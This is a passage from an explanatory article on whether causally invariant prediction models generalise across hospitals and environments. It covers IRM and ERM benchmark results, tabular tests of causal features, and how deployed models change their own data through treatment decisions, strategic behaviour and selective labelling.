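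Most methods have settings that researchers must choose, such as the size of IRM's penalty. They normally try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data, but here they have no data from the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three rules for choosing the settings, each using different data. They don't consider the rule in the bottom row a valid benchmark, because it uses data from the test environment, but it shows how much a better way of choosing settings might improve accuracy. The figures are average accuracies in the test environments.

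| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best method, all datasets | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment, left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Cases from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

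Under every rule, the best method beat ERM's average by less than one point. (The accuracies on the coloured digits are averages over three test environments, so they are not comparable with those of Arjovsky and colleagues.)

IRM clearly beats ERM on the coloured digits only in the bottom row, probably because ignoring colour lowers accuracy in the training environments, as it did in the original experiment. Choosing settings by that accuracy therefore selects the ones that let the network use colour, which IRM is meant to prevent. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. To choose settings as in the bottom row, a hospital would need labelled cases from the new site before deployment, and it could also train on those cases.

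ERM did better here than in earlier work, beating the best published results on four datasets by 0.8 to 2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect the reasons were a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, such as cropped or greyscale ones. They think of augmentation as a way of removing features, since a network often trained on grey pictures cannot rely on colour. Augmentation helps if the engineer happens to pick an alteration that destroys the shortcut. They did not use it on the digits because the shortcut there is well known.

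The choice of datasets matters as much as the choice of settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in six of the seven datasets, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. This is covariate shift, where Ahuja and colleagues found no reason to prefer IRM. The theory therefore predicts the near tie on those six datasets. *OoD Bench* (2022) makes the same distinction, classing PACS and another DomainBed dataset, VLCS, as cases of "diversity shift", where new kinds of image appear, and the coloured digits as a different problem caused by spurious correlation.

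### Later tests on images

Later work has mostly confirmed the result. Qiao and Low, in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, found no clear evidence that the specialised methods outperform ERM across standard benchmarks. This was despite their theory, which predicts that those methods have an advantage when some labels are wrong, because wrong labels make ERM depend more on spurious correlations. Researchers continue to report gains from new methods. For example, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*, use separate branches of a network for the object and its environment, and report that this compares favourably with the best existing methods on DomainBed.

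Such scores have become harder to interpret because modern networks start from weights pretrained on a large collection of images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that collections gathered from the web cover so many styles that they may already include the supposedly new environment. A network that classifies cartoons well after "training on photographs" may have seen cartoons during pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends training networks from scratch, or pretraining them without labels, and using several test environments.

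Specialised methods should do better where a strong and simple shortcut changes between environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that this describes the coloured digits and Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. The shifts in DomainBed are mostly subtler and involve many features. Even on the coloured digits, IRM's advantage over ERM in the paper is small. With 500 training images, IRM reached 72% accuracy in the new environment and ERM reached 69%. With 2,000 images, they reached 91% and 90%. Both differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

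The choice of training environments may matter more than the choice of method. In experiments on the coloured digits, *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) found that the standard methods did well where colour agreed with the label and poorly where the relation was reversed. Adding a training environment where colour mostly disagreed with the label brought accuracy in the worst environment much closer to the typical level, while adding another where colour agreed did not help. A hospital group would therefore need training data from at least one site where relying on the shortcut already leads to wrong predictions.

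Unlabelled images from the new site are easier to get, but using them does not guarantee good generalisation. On three datasets with spurious correlations, including Waterbirds, *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that most methods that use such images generalised poorly, and some did worse than ERM. Older methods of this kind try to make the network represent images from the old and new environments similarly, which can align the backgrounds rather than the birds. The paper's method, which guards against a range of plausible new environments, beat ERM by 38.9% on Waterbirds but by only 6.6% on coloured digits.

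### Sixteen tasks with named features

Image benchmarks cannot show whether causal features generalise, because nobody can list the causes in a picture. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tests the idea on tabular data about people, where each feature has a name. It covers 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural division into environments. For every task, Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by causal role, using published research, information from government agencies and advice from a medical practitioner.

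- A feature is causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue.
- A feature is arguably causal if it is causal, if it affects the outcome but the outcome may also affect it, or if an effect on the outcome is plausible but uncertain.
- A feature is anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

In the diabetes task, the environments are groups of people of different races. The four causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity is only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease count as anti-causal because diabetes makes them more likely. Health insurance also counts as anti-causal, because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to buy it.

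Nastl and Hardt then trained models on each set of features. They used decision-tree methods, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift, tuned each on data from the training environments, and measured accuracy there and in a new environment. The shift gap is the difference:

shift gap = accuracy in the new environment − accuracy in the training environment.

A gap of −0.05 means that the model's accuracy was five percentage points lower on the new data. A small gap alone doesn't show that a model is good, because predicting by coin toss also gives a gap of about zero.

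On all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training environment and the new one, allowing for statistical error. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and those using only the strictly causal ones did worst. The causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, the shift gap was significantly smaller with all features than with the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller gap in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and only because the model predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone.

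The differences varied widely in size. The table shows the approximate range of accuracies across the feature sets in three tasks, including a constant prediction as a baseline.

| Task | Features: all, arguably causal, causal | Accuracy in the training environment | Accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25, 17, 4 | 87.2–87.8% | 82.5–83.5% |
| Income | 23, 15, 4 | 70–80% | 60–80% |
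| Death in hospital | 7,491, 1,445, 5 | 90–96% | 87–89% |

The choice of features affects accuracy in predicting income, but changes it by only about one point for diabetes, because most people in the data don't have diabetes and always predicting "no" is already right for most of them. In seven of the 16 tasks, models trained on the causal features did little better than always predicting the more common answer. Nastl and Hardt's conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight.

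Comparing five features with 7,491 is lopsided, and the strict definition must leave out some real causes of death in hospital. A predictor with only some of the direct causes need not be invariant, as in the salt and blood pressure example. The arguably causal set is the fairer test. Its shift gap was indistinguishable from the full set's in 15 tasks, so leaving out the other features brought no gain in stability to offset any loss of accuracy.

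The anti-causal features gave the most surprising result, since in theory they are the riskiest to use in a new environment. In the five tasks that had them, they predicted no better than a constant in the training environment when used alone, and in two of those tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five. In the earlier example, dropping X₂ helped only under a large shift, and the shifts in these datasets were evidently not that large.

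### Causal methods and causal discovery

Nastl and Hardt tried IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods on the eight tasks that had enough training environments. These methods search for stable relationships that researchers might miss when they sort features by hand. None of them improved on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks. IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the hand-picked feature sets in three tasks, and risk extrapolation's in four. Nastl and Hardt suggest that these methods either found much the same causal features or had little predictive power.

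Algorithms for discovering causes mostly found none. Invariant causal prediction reported direct causes in one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers parts of a causal graph from which variables are independent of one another, reported them in four of 14 tasks, and a related algorithm did so in one of 14. One of PC's supposed causes of unemployment was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment. Invariant causal prediction's empty results are easier to defend, because the method is conservative by design.

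Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Only one task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly, had subsets that did better than the full set. All of those subsets lacked the feature that recorded which skill the question tested. That skill clearly affects the answer, so this exception doesn't support causal predictors either.

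They stress that none of this contradicts the minimax result, but they think tabular datasets like theirs are unlikely to meet its assumptions. In their simulations, as in earlier work on anchor regression, causal features predict better only when the shift is strong. They also note that social scientists never expected causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California.

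They also suggest why using all features works. If environments differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best predictor in one is the best in all, and modern methods often get close to the best predictor on tabular data. For such data, they advise training the best possible model on all features, and they place the burden of proof on those who recommend causal methods. That is reasonable for data like theirs, but accuracy is different from invariance. A hospital that treats everyone above a 20% predicted risk needs that prediction to correspond to the same actual risk at each site, and a less accurate model can meet that need.

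Nastl and Hardt name two tasks where causal methods may be useful: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change of clinical information system. Both tasks involve a change in how people provide or record care, while a difference between groups of survey respondents need not.

### Accuracy on the line

Across many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environment are also more accurate in the new one. This pattern is called accuracy on the line, because plotting the two accuracies against each other puts the models close to a rising line. It seems to show that spurious correlations do little harm in practice, because exploiting them should make a model more accurate in training but less accurate elsewhere.

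An invented example shows when that inference fails. Suppose that the lungs in an X-ray reveal the diagnosis 75% of the time and the style of a marker reveals it 85% of the time. Several models follow the marker in a share s of cases and the lungs in the rest. At a new hospital, the marker is right with probability q. The accuracies are then

training hospital: 0.75 + 0.10 × s,
new hospital: 0.75 + (q − 0.75) × s.

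If q is 0.80, the marker has become less reliable, but the models that rely on it most are still the most accurate at both hospitals. ERM looks best, and accuracy at the new hospital rises with training accuracy. If q is 0.60, that trend reverses, and the model with the best training score is the worst at the new hospital. Models that rely on the marker therefore score worse on a benchmark only if the marker becomes less reliable than the lungs.

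In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks are like the case with q at 0.80. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They audited the leading datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line, so those datasets cannot test whether a model relies on spurious features. To find better datasets, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

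Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical case that such benchmarks would miss. A network learned to detect collapsed lungs from images that often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. The tube is a good predictor in the records but useless for undiagnosed patients. The article also reports the researchers' advice not to average results across datasets, which can hide large differences like those in DomainBed. With settings chosen using the test environment, IRM scored almost 12 points higher than ERM on the coloured digits and more than five points lower on DomainNet, the largest dataset, yet their overall averages were within half a point of each other.

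This reply explains ERM's record but does not overturn it. A benchmark chosen because accuracy on the line fails there will make some accurate models look bad, and it cannot show how often such shifts occur in real hospitals. IRM may also fail on a benchmark where ERM fails. Both sides hold that avoiding unstable features helps only if the shift is severe enough, but they disagree about how common severe shifts are.

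Benchmarks that look harmless may hide some severe failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test data of widely used benchmarks for groups of cases on which models that were more accurate in training were less accurate in the new environment. They found such groups across the benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test cases. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a summary from MIT's medical engineering institute (IMES), gives a clinical example in which chest X-ray models with better overall performance were worse at diagnosing patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the central part of the chest).

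A search designed to find reversals tends to find some by chance, so the size of the groups alone is weak evidence. The X-ray example is stronger evidence because the patients share a recognisable condition, which a hospital can check for in its own data. Images also give a network more chances to learn a shortcut than a table of 25 named features does. The X-ray failures and the tabular results of Nastl and Hardt may therefore both be typical of their kind of data.

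### Comparisons in medicine

Clinical researchers have seldom compared these methods directly. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) searched for methods that help a clinical prediction model work in new populations without later adjustment. They covered work on tabular data up to September 2023, and only 18 of 1,761 articles qualified. The methods in those articles include graph surgery and other causal methods, which the reviewers say are rarely used in practice. They suggest that future research compare the methods on simulated and real data.

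The most relevant test they describe on real records did not use a causal method. Reps (2022) trained logistic regressions on five healthcare databases, then combined the models from four and tested the combination on the fifth, repeating this with each database as the test. The combined models discriminated better on the new database but were poorly calibrated. Better discrimination would help a ward that only needs to know which patients are at highest risk, but a clinic that starts treatment at a fixed level of risk would treat too many or too few patients until somebody recalibrated the model.

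Simulations can show when an invariance method is the wrong choice. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) studies diagnosis from a measurement X, such as a heart trace, that the disease Y affects. Another variable V, such as age or body mass index, also affects X and differs between populations. Many diagnostic models ignore V. Blaas and colleagues show that how a model should handle V depends on why V is related to the disease.

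If V is a cause of the disease, the model should include it. In one of their simulations, V is a trait that 40% of the training patients have. The disease affects 90% of patients with the trait and 80% of those without it. In patients without the trait, the measurement averages 1 if they are sick and −1 if they are healthy. In patients with the trait, the averages are −3 and 3, so a high value indicates health. Their equations imply the following risks for a patient whose measurement is 2.

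| | Risk where 40% have the trait | Risk where 90% have the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Trait unknown | 92% | 47% |
| Patient without the trait | over 99% | over 99% |
| Patient with the trait | under 1% | under 1% |

A model that ignores the trait learns the 92% and applies it everywhere. In the simulation, it did worse than random guessing once more than 80% of patients had the trait. The model that used the trait did no worse when the mix changed. Blaas and colleagues also tried a method that forces the network's representation to be independent of V. It did better than ignoring V under some shifts and worse under others, and was not robust in general, even though they had chosen settings that favoured it. The method treats V as a nuisance variable, but here V carries information about who is ill.

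Including V can make a model less robust than ignoring it if V is related to the disease only through a hidden common cause and the overall rate of disease stays the same. The advice is then reversed, and invariance methods are preferable. In another simulation where V causes the disease, the measurement was so informative that all the models stayed close to the best possible performance, even under strong shifts.

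Doctors often know whether age or weight contributes to a disease, so they can judge this better than an algorithm can. Blaas and colleagues think that assuming a fixed rate of disease is unrealistic in much of medicine, since an older population will have more heart disease. A hospital that applies an invariance method without asking about causes could therefore remove the variable that would have kept its model accurate.

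### Test data that no model had changed

All these comparisons use environments that existed before the test. Researchers divided existing records by place or group, altered images, or simulated patients with equations. The data may well reflect earlier decisions by doctors, as the chest tubes do, but no prediction by a model under test reached a doctor or changed an outcome. For example, Nastl and Hardt's models predicted death in hospital for patients whose outcomes were already recorded.

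In the earlier readmissions example, a model trained at one hospital and tested on old records from another could correctly predict patients' risk of readmission if no nurse called them, at both hospitals, and so appear perfectly invariant. Its predictions would become wrong as soon as the second hospital used them to decide whom to call.

Benchmarks also rank models by testing them all on the same cases. That is fair when the shift comes from outside, as when winter affects car crashes regardless of which model predicts them. But two readmission models with equal accuracy on old records may flag different patients. Nurses would then call different people, and those calls would change the outcomes on which each model is judged.

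## Whether invariance holds when the model causes the shift

In the tests on real data, the hospitals, regions and groups of people differed for reasons unrelated to the models. We can treat deployment as another change of environment and ask whether a model stays reliable once people act on it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) represents deployment with an indicator D. When D = 0, nobody sees the predictions, and the outcome Y depends on the features X and on unrecorded factors. When D = 1, staff see the predictions, which also affect Y. A predictor is invariant across deployment if E[Y | prediction] is the same for D = 0 and D = 1.

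In this set-up, the environment acts directly on the outcome, which invariance methods usually assume does not happen. Wald and colleagues explicitly rule out such an effect, because it could make P(Y | X) in a new environment arbitrarily different from anything in the training data. Whether a deployed model breaks the assumption depends on how it changes the data. It can change decisions that affect outcomes, give people a reason to change their features, and determine whose outcomes are recorded.

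### Decisions that change outcomes

The radiotherapy model predicts survival from tumour growth, which is a cause of survival and so a suitable feature under the theory of causal prediction. Yet survival among patients with fast-growing tumours fell from 50% to 30% after deployment, although the biology of the tumours had not changed. Treatment is also a direct cause of survival, and the model left it out. The omission did no harm while everyone got radiotherapy, because a variable that never changes carries no information. Van Amsterdam and colleagues explain the example by the change in treatment policy. The explanation that the model lacked a direct cause is an inference from Peters and colleagues' rule that a causal model needs all of them.

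Adding the treatment T restores stability. With the invented figures used earlier, six-month survival is as follows.

| | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Fast tumours | 50% | 30% |

Deployment changes none of these four numbers, so P(Y | X, T) stays fixed. P(Y | X) is an average of the two numbers in each row, weighted by the share of patients who get treatment. For fast tumours, that share fell from 1 to 0, which moved P(Y | X) from 50% to 30%.

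This matches the advice of Blaas and colleagues to include any trait that causes the disease. But a patient already has the trait when the model makes its prediction, whereas staff choose the treatment afterwards. A model that includes T must therefore give each patient two risks, one for each choice.

The problem is not specific to treatment. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study any prediction that affects the outcome of the person it concerns. Writing ŷ for the prediction, they start from

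P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | ŷ, X) × P(ŷ | X), summed over all predictions ŷ.

The last factor is the deployed model itself, so the relation between features and outcomes in the records depends on which model was in use. Suppose that a prediction moves the outcome by α times its own value, and that someone trains a predictor on records from the time of an old model. When a new model replaces the old one, the predictor's squared error rises by

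α² × E[(old prediction − new prediction)²].

A lender, for example, may charge more interest to people with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. If α is 0.2 and the new model predicts a 50% risk for a borrower when the old one predicted 20%, the actual risk rises by six percentage points. A predictor trained on the old records does not account for this increase. The extra error disappears only if predictions have no effect or the two models make the same prediction for everyone. The paper gives upper and lower bounds for a range of error measures, and the two bounds are equal for squared error.

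The medical centre can know that P(Y | X, T) is stable without knowing its values. The centre's old records contain only the left column of the table, because everyone got radiotherapy. If untreated patients with fast tumours had a 60% chance of survival, withdrawing treatment would have helped them, but the old records would be the same. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove more generally that if the deployed model always gives the same prediction for the same features, the records are not enough to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features.

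Data from more hospitals would not help if every hospital treated all its patients. Growth rate would pass every invariance test, but the model would still fail once a hospital used it to withhold treatment.

### Hospitals with different treatment policies

Policies often differ between hospitals, and then the problem arises before the model is deployed. This argument applies the definition of an invariant predictor to the radiotherapy figures and does not come from a published paper. Hospital A gives radiotherapy to every patient and hospital B gives it to none. Half of the patients at each hospital have fast tumours.

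A predictor that uses only growth rate can give the two groups different scores or the same score. If the scores differ, patients with the score for fast tumours have 50% survival at A and 30% at B. If everyone gets the same score, survival at that score is 60% at A and 50% at B. Neither predictor is invariant, so no training method can find an invariant predictor based on growth rate alone. Invariant causal prediction would reject both the empty subset and the subset with growth rate, and report no causes, even though growth rate is a cause of survival at both hospitals.

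For more general features x, the difference between the hospitals is

P_A(Y = 1 | x) − P_B(Y = 1 | x) = (π_A(x) − π_B(x)) × (effect of treatment on patients with features x),

where π is again the share of such patients who get treatment. This is the equation that compared one hospital before and after deployment, with two hospitals in place of the two periods. P(Y | X) is the same at both hospitals only if, for every x, their policies agree or the treatment has no effect. A coarser predictor can still be invariant by luck. If 75% of B's patients had slow tumours, overall survival would be 60% at both hospitals, and a constant prediction would pass.

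The equation also suggests that an invariance method would tend to keep features such as an incurable second illness, which carries much the same risk at every hospital, and drop features such as a condition that one hospital treats well and another neglects. The resulting predictor could be reliable mainly for risks that no hospital can reduce, which would make it little use for deciding whom to treat.

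Including T as a feature seems to solve this, but we can't check with these two hospitals, because all the treated patients are at A and all the untreated ones are at B. T identifies the hospital, much as the X-ray networks did. The comparison becomes informative if each hospital treats some but not all patients with each kind of tumour. Suppose A treats 80% of patients and B treats 20%, chosen at random. Survival with fast tumours is then 46% at A and 34% at B, but at both hospitals it is 50% among treated patients and 30% among untreated ones.

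The lottery matters because doctors normally choose patients for reasons that may not be in the records. Suppose half of the patients with fast tumours are frail, and frailty is not recorded. Radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 30% for the frail patients and from 40% to 70% for the others, so the averages are still 30% without treatment and 50% with it. If doctors treat only those who are not frail, the records show 70% survival with treatment and 20% without, an apparent benefit of 50 points when the true average benefit is 20. If the hospital then starts treating everyone, survival among treated patients drops from 70% to 50%, so P(Y | X, T) changes too. Conditioning on treatment gives a stable relation only if the records include every factor that affects both the doctors' decisions and survival.

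### Effects that stay the same when outcomes do not

Some differences between hospitals affect the outcome directly. Better nursing, for example, may raise survival for treated and untreated patients alike, and then no set of features gives an invariant prediction. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues, 2023) shows that a hospital may still be able to learn whom to treat.

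In their example, e is 1 in one environment and −1 in the other, U is a hidden variable, and

X = eU + noise, and Y = 2e + X + U + T(1 + X) + noise.

U and the noise terms all have mean 0 and variance 1, and a higher Y is better. For a patient with X = 1, the equations imply these average outcomes.

| | Environment 1 | Environment −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without treatment | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| With treatment | 5.5 | 0.5 |

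The outcomes have little in common, but treatment adds 2 in both environments, and it adds 1 + X for patients in general. Saengkyongam and colleagues call a set of features effect-invariant if the effect of treatment given those features is the same in every environment. In one sample from this example, a test for invariant outcomes gave a p-value of 0.01 and a test for invariant effects gave 0.64, so only the hypothesis of invariant outcomes looks false. A hospital in a third environment could not predict Y, but it would know to treat patients with X above −1. Under the paper's assumptions, policies learned in this way do better in new environments than the best policy that ignores the features. If the environments are varied enough, these policies also have the best worst-case performance.

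An earlier, stricter method, in *Invariant Policy Learning* (2021), searches for sets of features that give an invariant outcome for each action, then picks the best policy based on one of those sets. In the example, it would find none. Both methods assume that past treatment depended only on recorded features. Saengkyongam and colleagues also require that every treatment had some chance of being chosen for every kind of patient, which rules out records from a hospital that treated everyone.

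Effect invariance also depends on how one measures the effect. A drug that halves everyone's risk of a heart attack prevents five heart attacks per hundred patients where the risk is 10%, and twenty where it is 40%. The relative reduction in risk is the same in both cases, but the difference between treated and untreated risk, which Saengkyongam and colleagues use, is not invariant.

### People who change their features

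Patients seldom gain by fooling a risk score, but borrowers, job applicants and drivers often do. Strategic classification is the study of models whose subjects know how the model works and adapt to it. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give the example of an insurer that prices policies by the car's safety features and its colour, both of which correlate with claims. Installing safety features lowers both the driver's premium and the risk of a claim, while picking a different colour lowers only the premium.

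*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines gaming and improvement in causal terms. A person with features x makes the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), the new score minus the cost of the change. This change is an intervention on the causal graph, and it counts as gaming if it alters the prediction but not the outcome Y, and as improvement if it alters the prediction and raises Y. The running example is a software company that screens applicants by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, rewarding it improves the applicants, but if good engineers simply contribute more, applicants will contribute more without getting any better.

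A company therefore cannot design good incentives without causal knowledge, as Miller and colleagues prove. They turn any procedure for finding classifiers that lead to improvement into one for discovering the causal graph. Roughly, they set the costs of changing features so that people can change only one. If the procedure then finds a classifier that makes people improve, that feature must affect Y. Repeating this with other costs reveals more of the graph, so the design problem is at least as hard as causal discovery.

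Avoiding non-causal features is a useful rule of thumb, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Miller and colleagues describe a model that uses only Z in the graph X → Y → Z and still leads people to improve, because changing X and Z together takes less effort than changing Z alone. For example, a student who practises old exam papers to get a better mark may also learn the subject.

Whether invariance holds depends on which features people change and on what else affects the outcome. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) separates the recorded features into those that cause Y and those that only correlate with its unrecorded causes. The insurance example, with invented figures, illustrates the paper's results. An insurer has 200 drivers. The 100 who have the feature that earns a discount have a 10% risk of a claim, and the 100 who lack it have a 20% risk.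 Fifty of the drivers without the feature then acquire it to get the discount.

| What the 50 drivers change | Their risk afterwards | Claim rate among all 150 with the feature | Expected claims, all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the discount) | 20% | 10% (of 100 drivers) | 30 |
| Colour of the car | 20% | 13.3% | 30 |
| Safety equipment that accounts for the whole difference in risk | 10% | 10% | 25 |
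| Safety equipment that careful drivers were more likely to have already | 15% | 11.7% | 27.5 |

With colour, both P(X) and P(Y | X) change, because drivers who change colour keep their old risk. With safety equipment that accounts for the whole difference in risk, only P(X) changes. Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove that this holds for any classifier that uses only causal features, provided that those features are independent of the unrecorded causes. That condition fails in the last row, where part of the original difference in risk came from careful driving. Buying equipment does not make people drive more carefully, so the model's 10% estimate is too low even though the model uses a real cause.

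Kühne and colleagues give the corresponding guarantee for predictors based on all the causal parents of Y. Someone who cares only about the prediction cannot change it without changing a cause of Y, and P(Y | parents) stays the same. The guarantee requires that nobody acts on Y except through the features. Drivers meet that condition if all they can do is alter their cars, but doctors violate it when they treat a patient because of a score. A predictor that resists gaming may therefore still fail once a hospital acts on it.

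Another difficulty is that a recorded feature may change for several reasons. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that people often act on unrecorded factors, only some of which affect Y, so it can be meaningless to call the recorded feature causal. An applicant's test score goes up if they study the subject, but also if a friend passes on the questions. Timing can also matter. Kühne and colleagues cite research on car insurers that monitored drivers for a limited period to set their premiums. The drivers changed their behaviour during that period, which made the predictions worse.

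Using only the parents also discards information, so Kühne and colleagues recommend a larger set, the stable blanket. It adds the effects of Y that nobody can manipulate, directly or indirectly, and the other causes of those effects. They prove that it is never worse than the parents against two common kinds of opponent, one that tries to maximise the model's error and one that wants a high or low prediction but is penalised for changing features.

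Kühne and colleagues tested the idea on a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured light source and light sensors at three positions. The task was to predict a yes-or-no outcome calculated from one infrared sensor. An opponent tried to lower the average prediction by interfering with the sensors at the third position. It succeeded only against the model that used every sensor, which also had the largest error when the opponent could interfere strongly. A method that chose features by testing for invariance picked the light settings and the sensors at the second position, and had the lowest error under all but the weakest interference. Using the light settings alone, a choice based on the device's published partial graph, predicted less well. They suspect that background light reaches all the sensors and is missing from the graph.

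Restricting a model to causal features can reduce its accuracy in the long run too. Horowitz and Rosenfeld used real data on card fraud and spam to simulate how people respond to a model over ten rounds of retraining. A model restricted to causal features improved much less over time than their own method, which uses all the features and anticipates how both people and outcomes will change. On the card fraud data, their method reached an accuracy of 87.8%, against 66.7% for ordinary training, partly by getting people to make changes that improved their outcomes (Y). Despite those improvements, average welfare, which the paper defines as people's utility minus their costs, was lower with their method (−0.65) than with ordinary training (0.25).

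### Outcomes that nobody records

A model can also alter the data without affecting anyone's features or outcome, by influencing whose outcomes are observed. A bank learns whether someone defaults only if it grants the loan, and a hospital learns whether a shadow is cancer only if someone takes a biopsy. Boeken and colleagues call this selective labelling and discuss it alongside the effects of predictions on outcomes. The arguments in the rest of this part are inferred from the definitions, and their figures are invented.

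Let S = 1 if the outcome is recorded. If S depends only on X, then P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X), and the recorded cases show the correct risk for every value of X they include. A strict threshold on f(X) meets this condition, but the bank records no outcomes for applicants below the threshold, so it cannot find out whether it was wrong to reject them.

The condition fails when staff use information that is missing from the records. Suppose a group of applicants have identical recorded features, but half have a 10% risk of default and half have a 30% risk. When the bank lent to all of them, 20% defaulted. Its new model marks the group as borderline, so a loan officer interviews them and lends only to the safer half. Recorded defaults drop to 10%, although the risk in the group has not changed. A model retrained on these records would predict a 10% risk, and if the bank then approved the whole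 group automatically, 20% would default.

Counting missing outcomes as negative does even more damage. Take 1,000 patients, half with a low score and a 5% cancer rate and half with a high score and a 20% rate. When everyone has a biopsy, doctors find 25 cancers in the first group and 100 in the second, and the AUC is 0.67. The hospital then limits biopsies to high-scoring patients and records all others as healthy. The 25 cancers in the low-scoring group are now missing from the records, and the AUC rises to 0.78.

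Comparing hospitals would not expose this if they all used the model in the same way. Each would record a cancer rate of 0% among patients with a low score and 20% among the rest, so the model would look invariant. A hospital that still did biopsies on everyone would find the 5% rate among patients with a low score. An invariance test can detect this, or any other change a model makes to its data, only if the environments differ in whether or how people use the model.

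### The conflict between invariance and benefit

If a model that was supposed to improve the outcome turns out to be invariant between the periods before and after deployment, it has usually failed, even though invariance would normally count as a success.

The argument takes from Wald and colleagues the link between calibration in every environment and invariance. The rest is an inference from the definitions and not a theorem in their paper. In any period, the average outcome is

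E[Y] = Σ P(f(X) = a) × E[Y | f(X) = a], summed over all scores a.

If deployment leaves the mix of patients P(X) unchanged, it also leaves the share of patients with each score unchanged, so the first factor is the same before and after. If the model is invariant across deployment, the second factor is the same too. E[Y] therefore cannot have moved. For a calibrated model this is even easier to see, because E[Y | f(X) = a] = a in both periods, and the average outcome equals the average prediction both times:

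E_before[Y] = E[f(X)] = E_after[Y].

A hospital that requires invariance across deployment rules out every model that would change average survival, including those that would raise it.

The calibration theorem of van Amsterdam and colleagues makes stronger assumptions than the argument about averages and reaches a stronger conclusion. With two kinds of patient, a model that stays calibrated has not changed any group's outcome. The argument about averages holds for any number of features, any previous policy and any way of using the score, but it doesn't cover individual groups. In the earlier example, a drug's good and bad effects cancelled out among patients with the same score, so the model stayed calibrated even though half of those patients were worse off.

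Boeken and colleagues define two quantities that express the same conflict. The performative bias is the change in E[Y | X] caused by deployment, and the deployment effect is the change in E[Y]. With P(X) fixed, the deployment effect is the average of the performative bias. In the radiotherapy example, the bias is −20 points for fast tumours and 0 for slow ones, so the deployment effect is −10 points. In the paper's simulated example, staff act on every predicted risk above one half and prevent the bad outcome entirely. The average rate of that outcome falls from about 1 in 2 to about 1 in 33. The performative bias in this case is the reduction in risk that the system was built to achieve.

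Real calibration is never exact, so the average outcome can change somewhat without the model failing a calibration check. If predicted and observed risks differ by at most ε at every score in both periods, the average outcome can have moved by at most 2ε. This is a tight limit for a common outcome. But sepsis developed in 7% of the hospital stays that Wong and colleagues studied, so a tolerance of one percentage point would allow a drop from 7% to 5%, which is more than a quarter of all cases. A model could therefore pass a reasonable check after doing much good or as much harm.

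Invariance and benefit are compatible, however, if a model works by getting people to change causes that it already uses as features. In the insurance example, when safety equipment accounts for the whole difference in risk, the model stays perfectly calibrated while expected claims fall from 30 to 25. More drivers now have the equipment, so P(X) has changed and the average prediction falls with the average risk. Most clinical models are instead meant to work by changing treatment, which is not one of their features.

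### What changes when the model includes treatment

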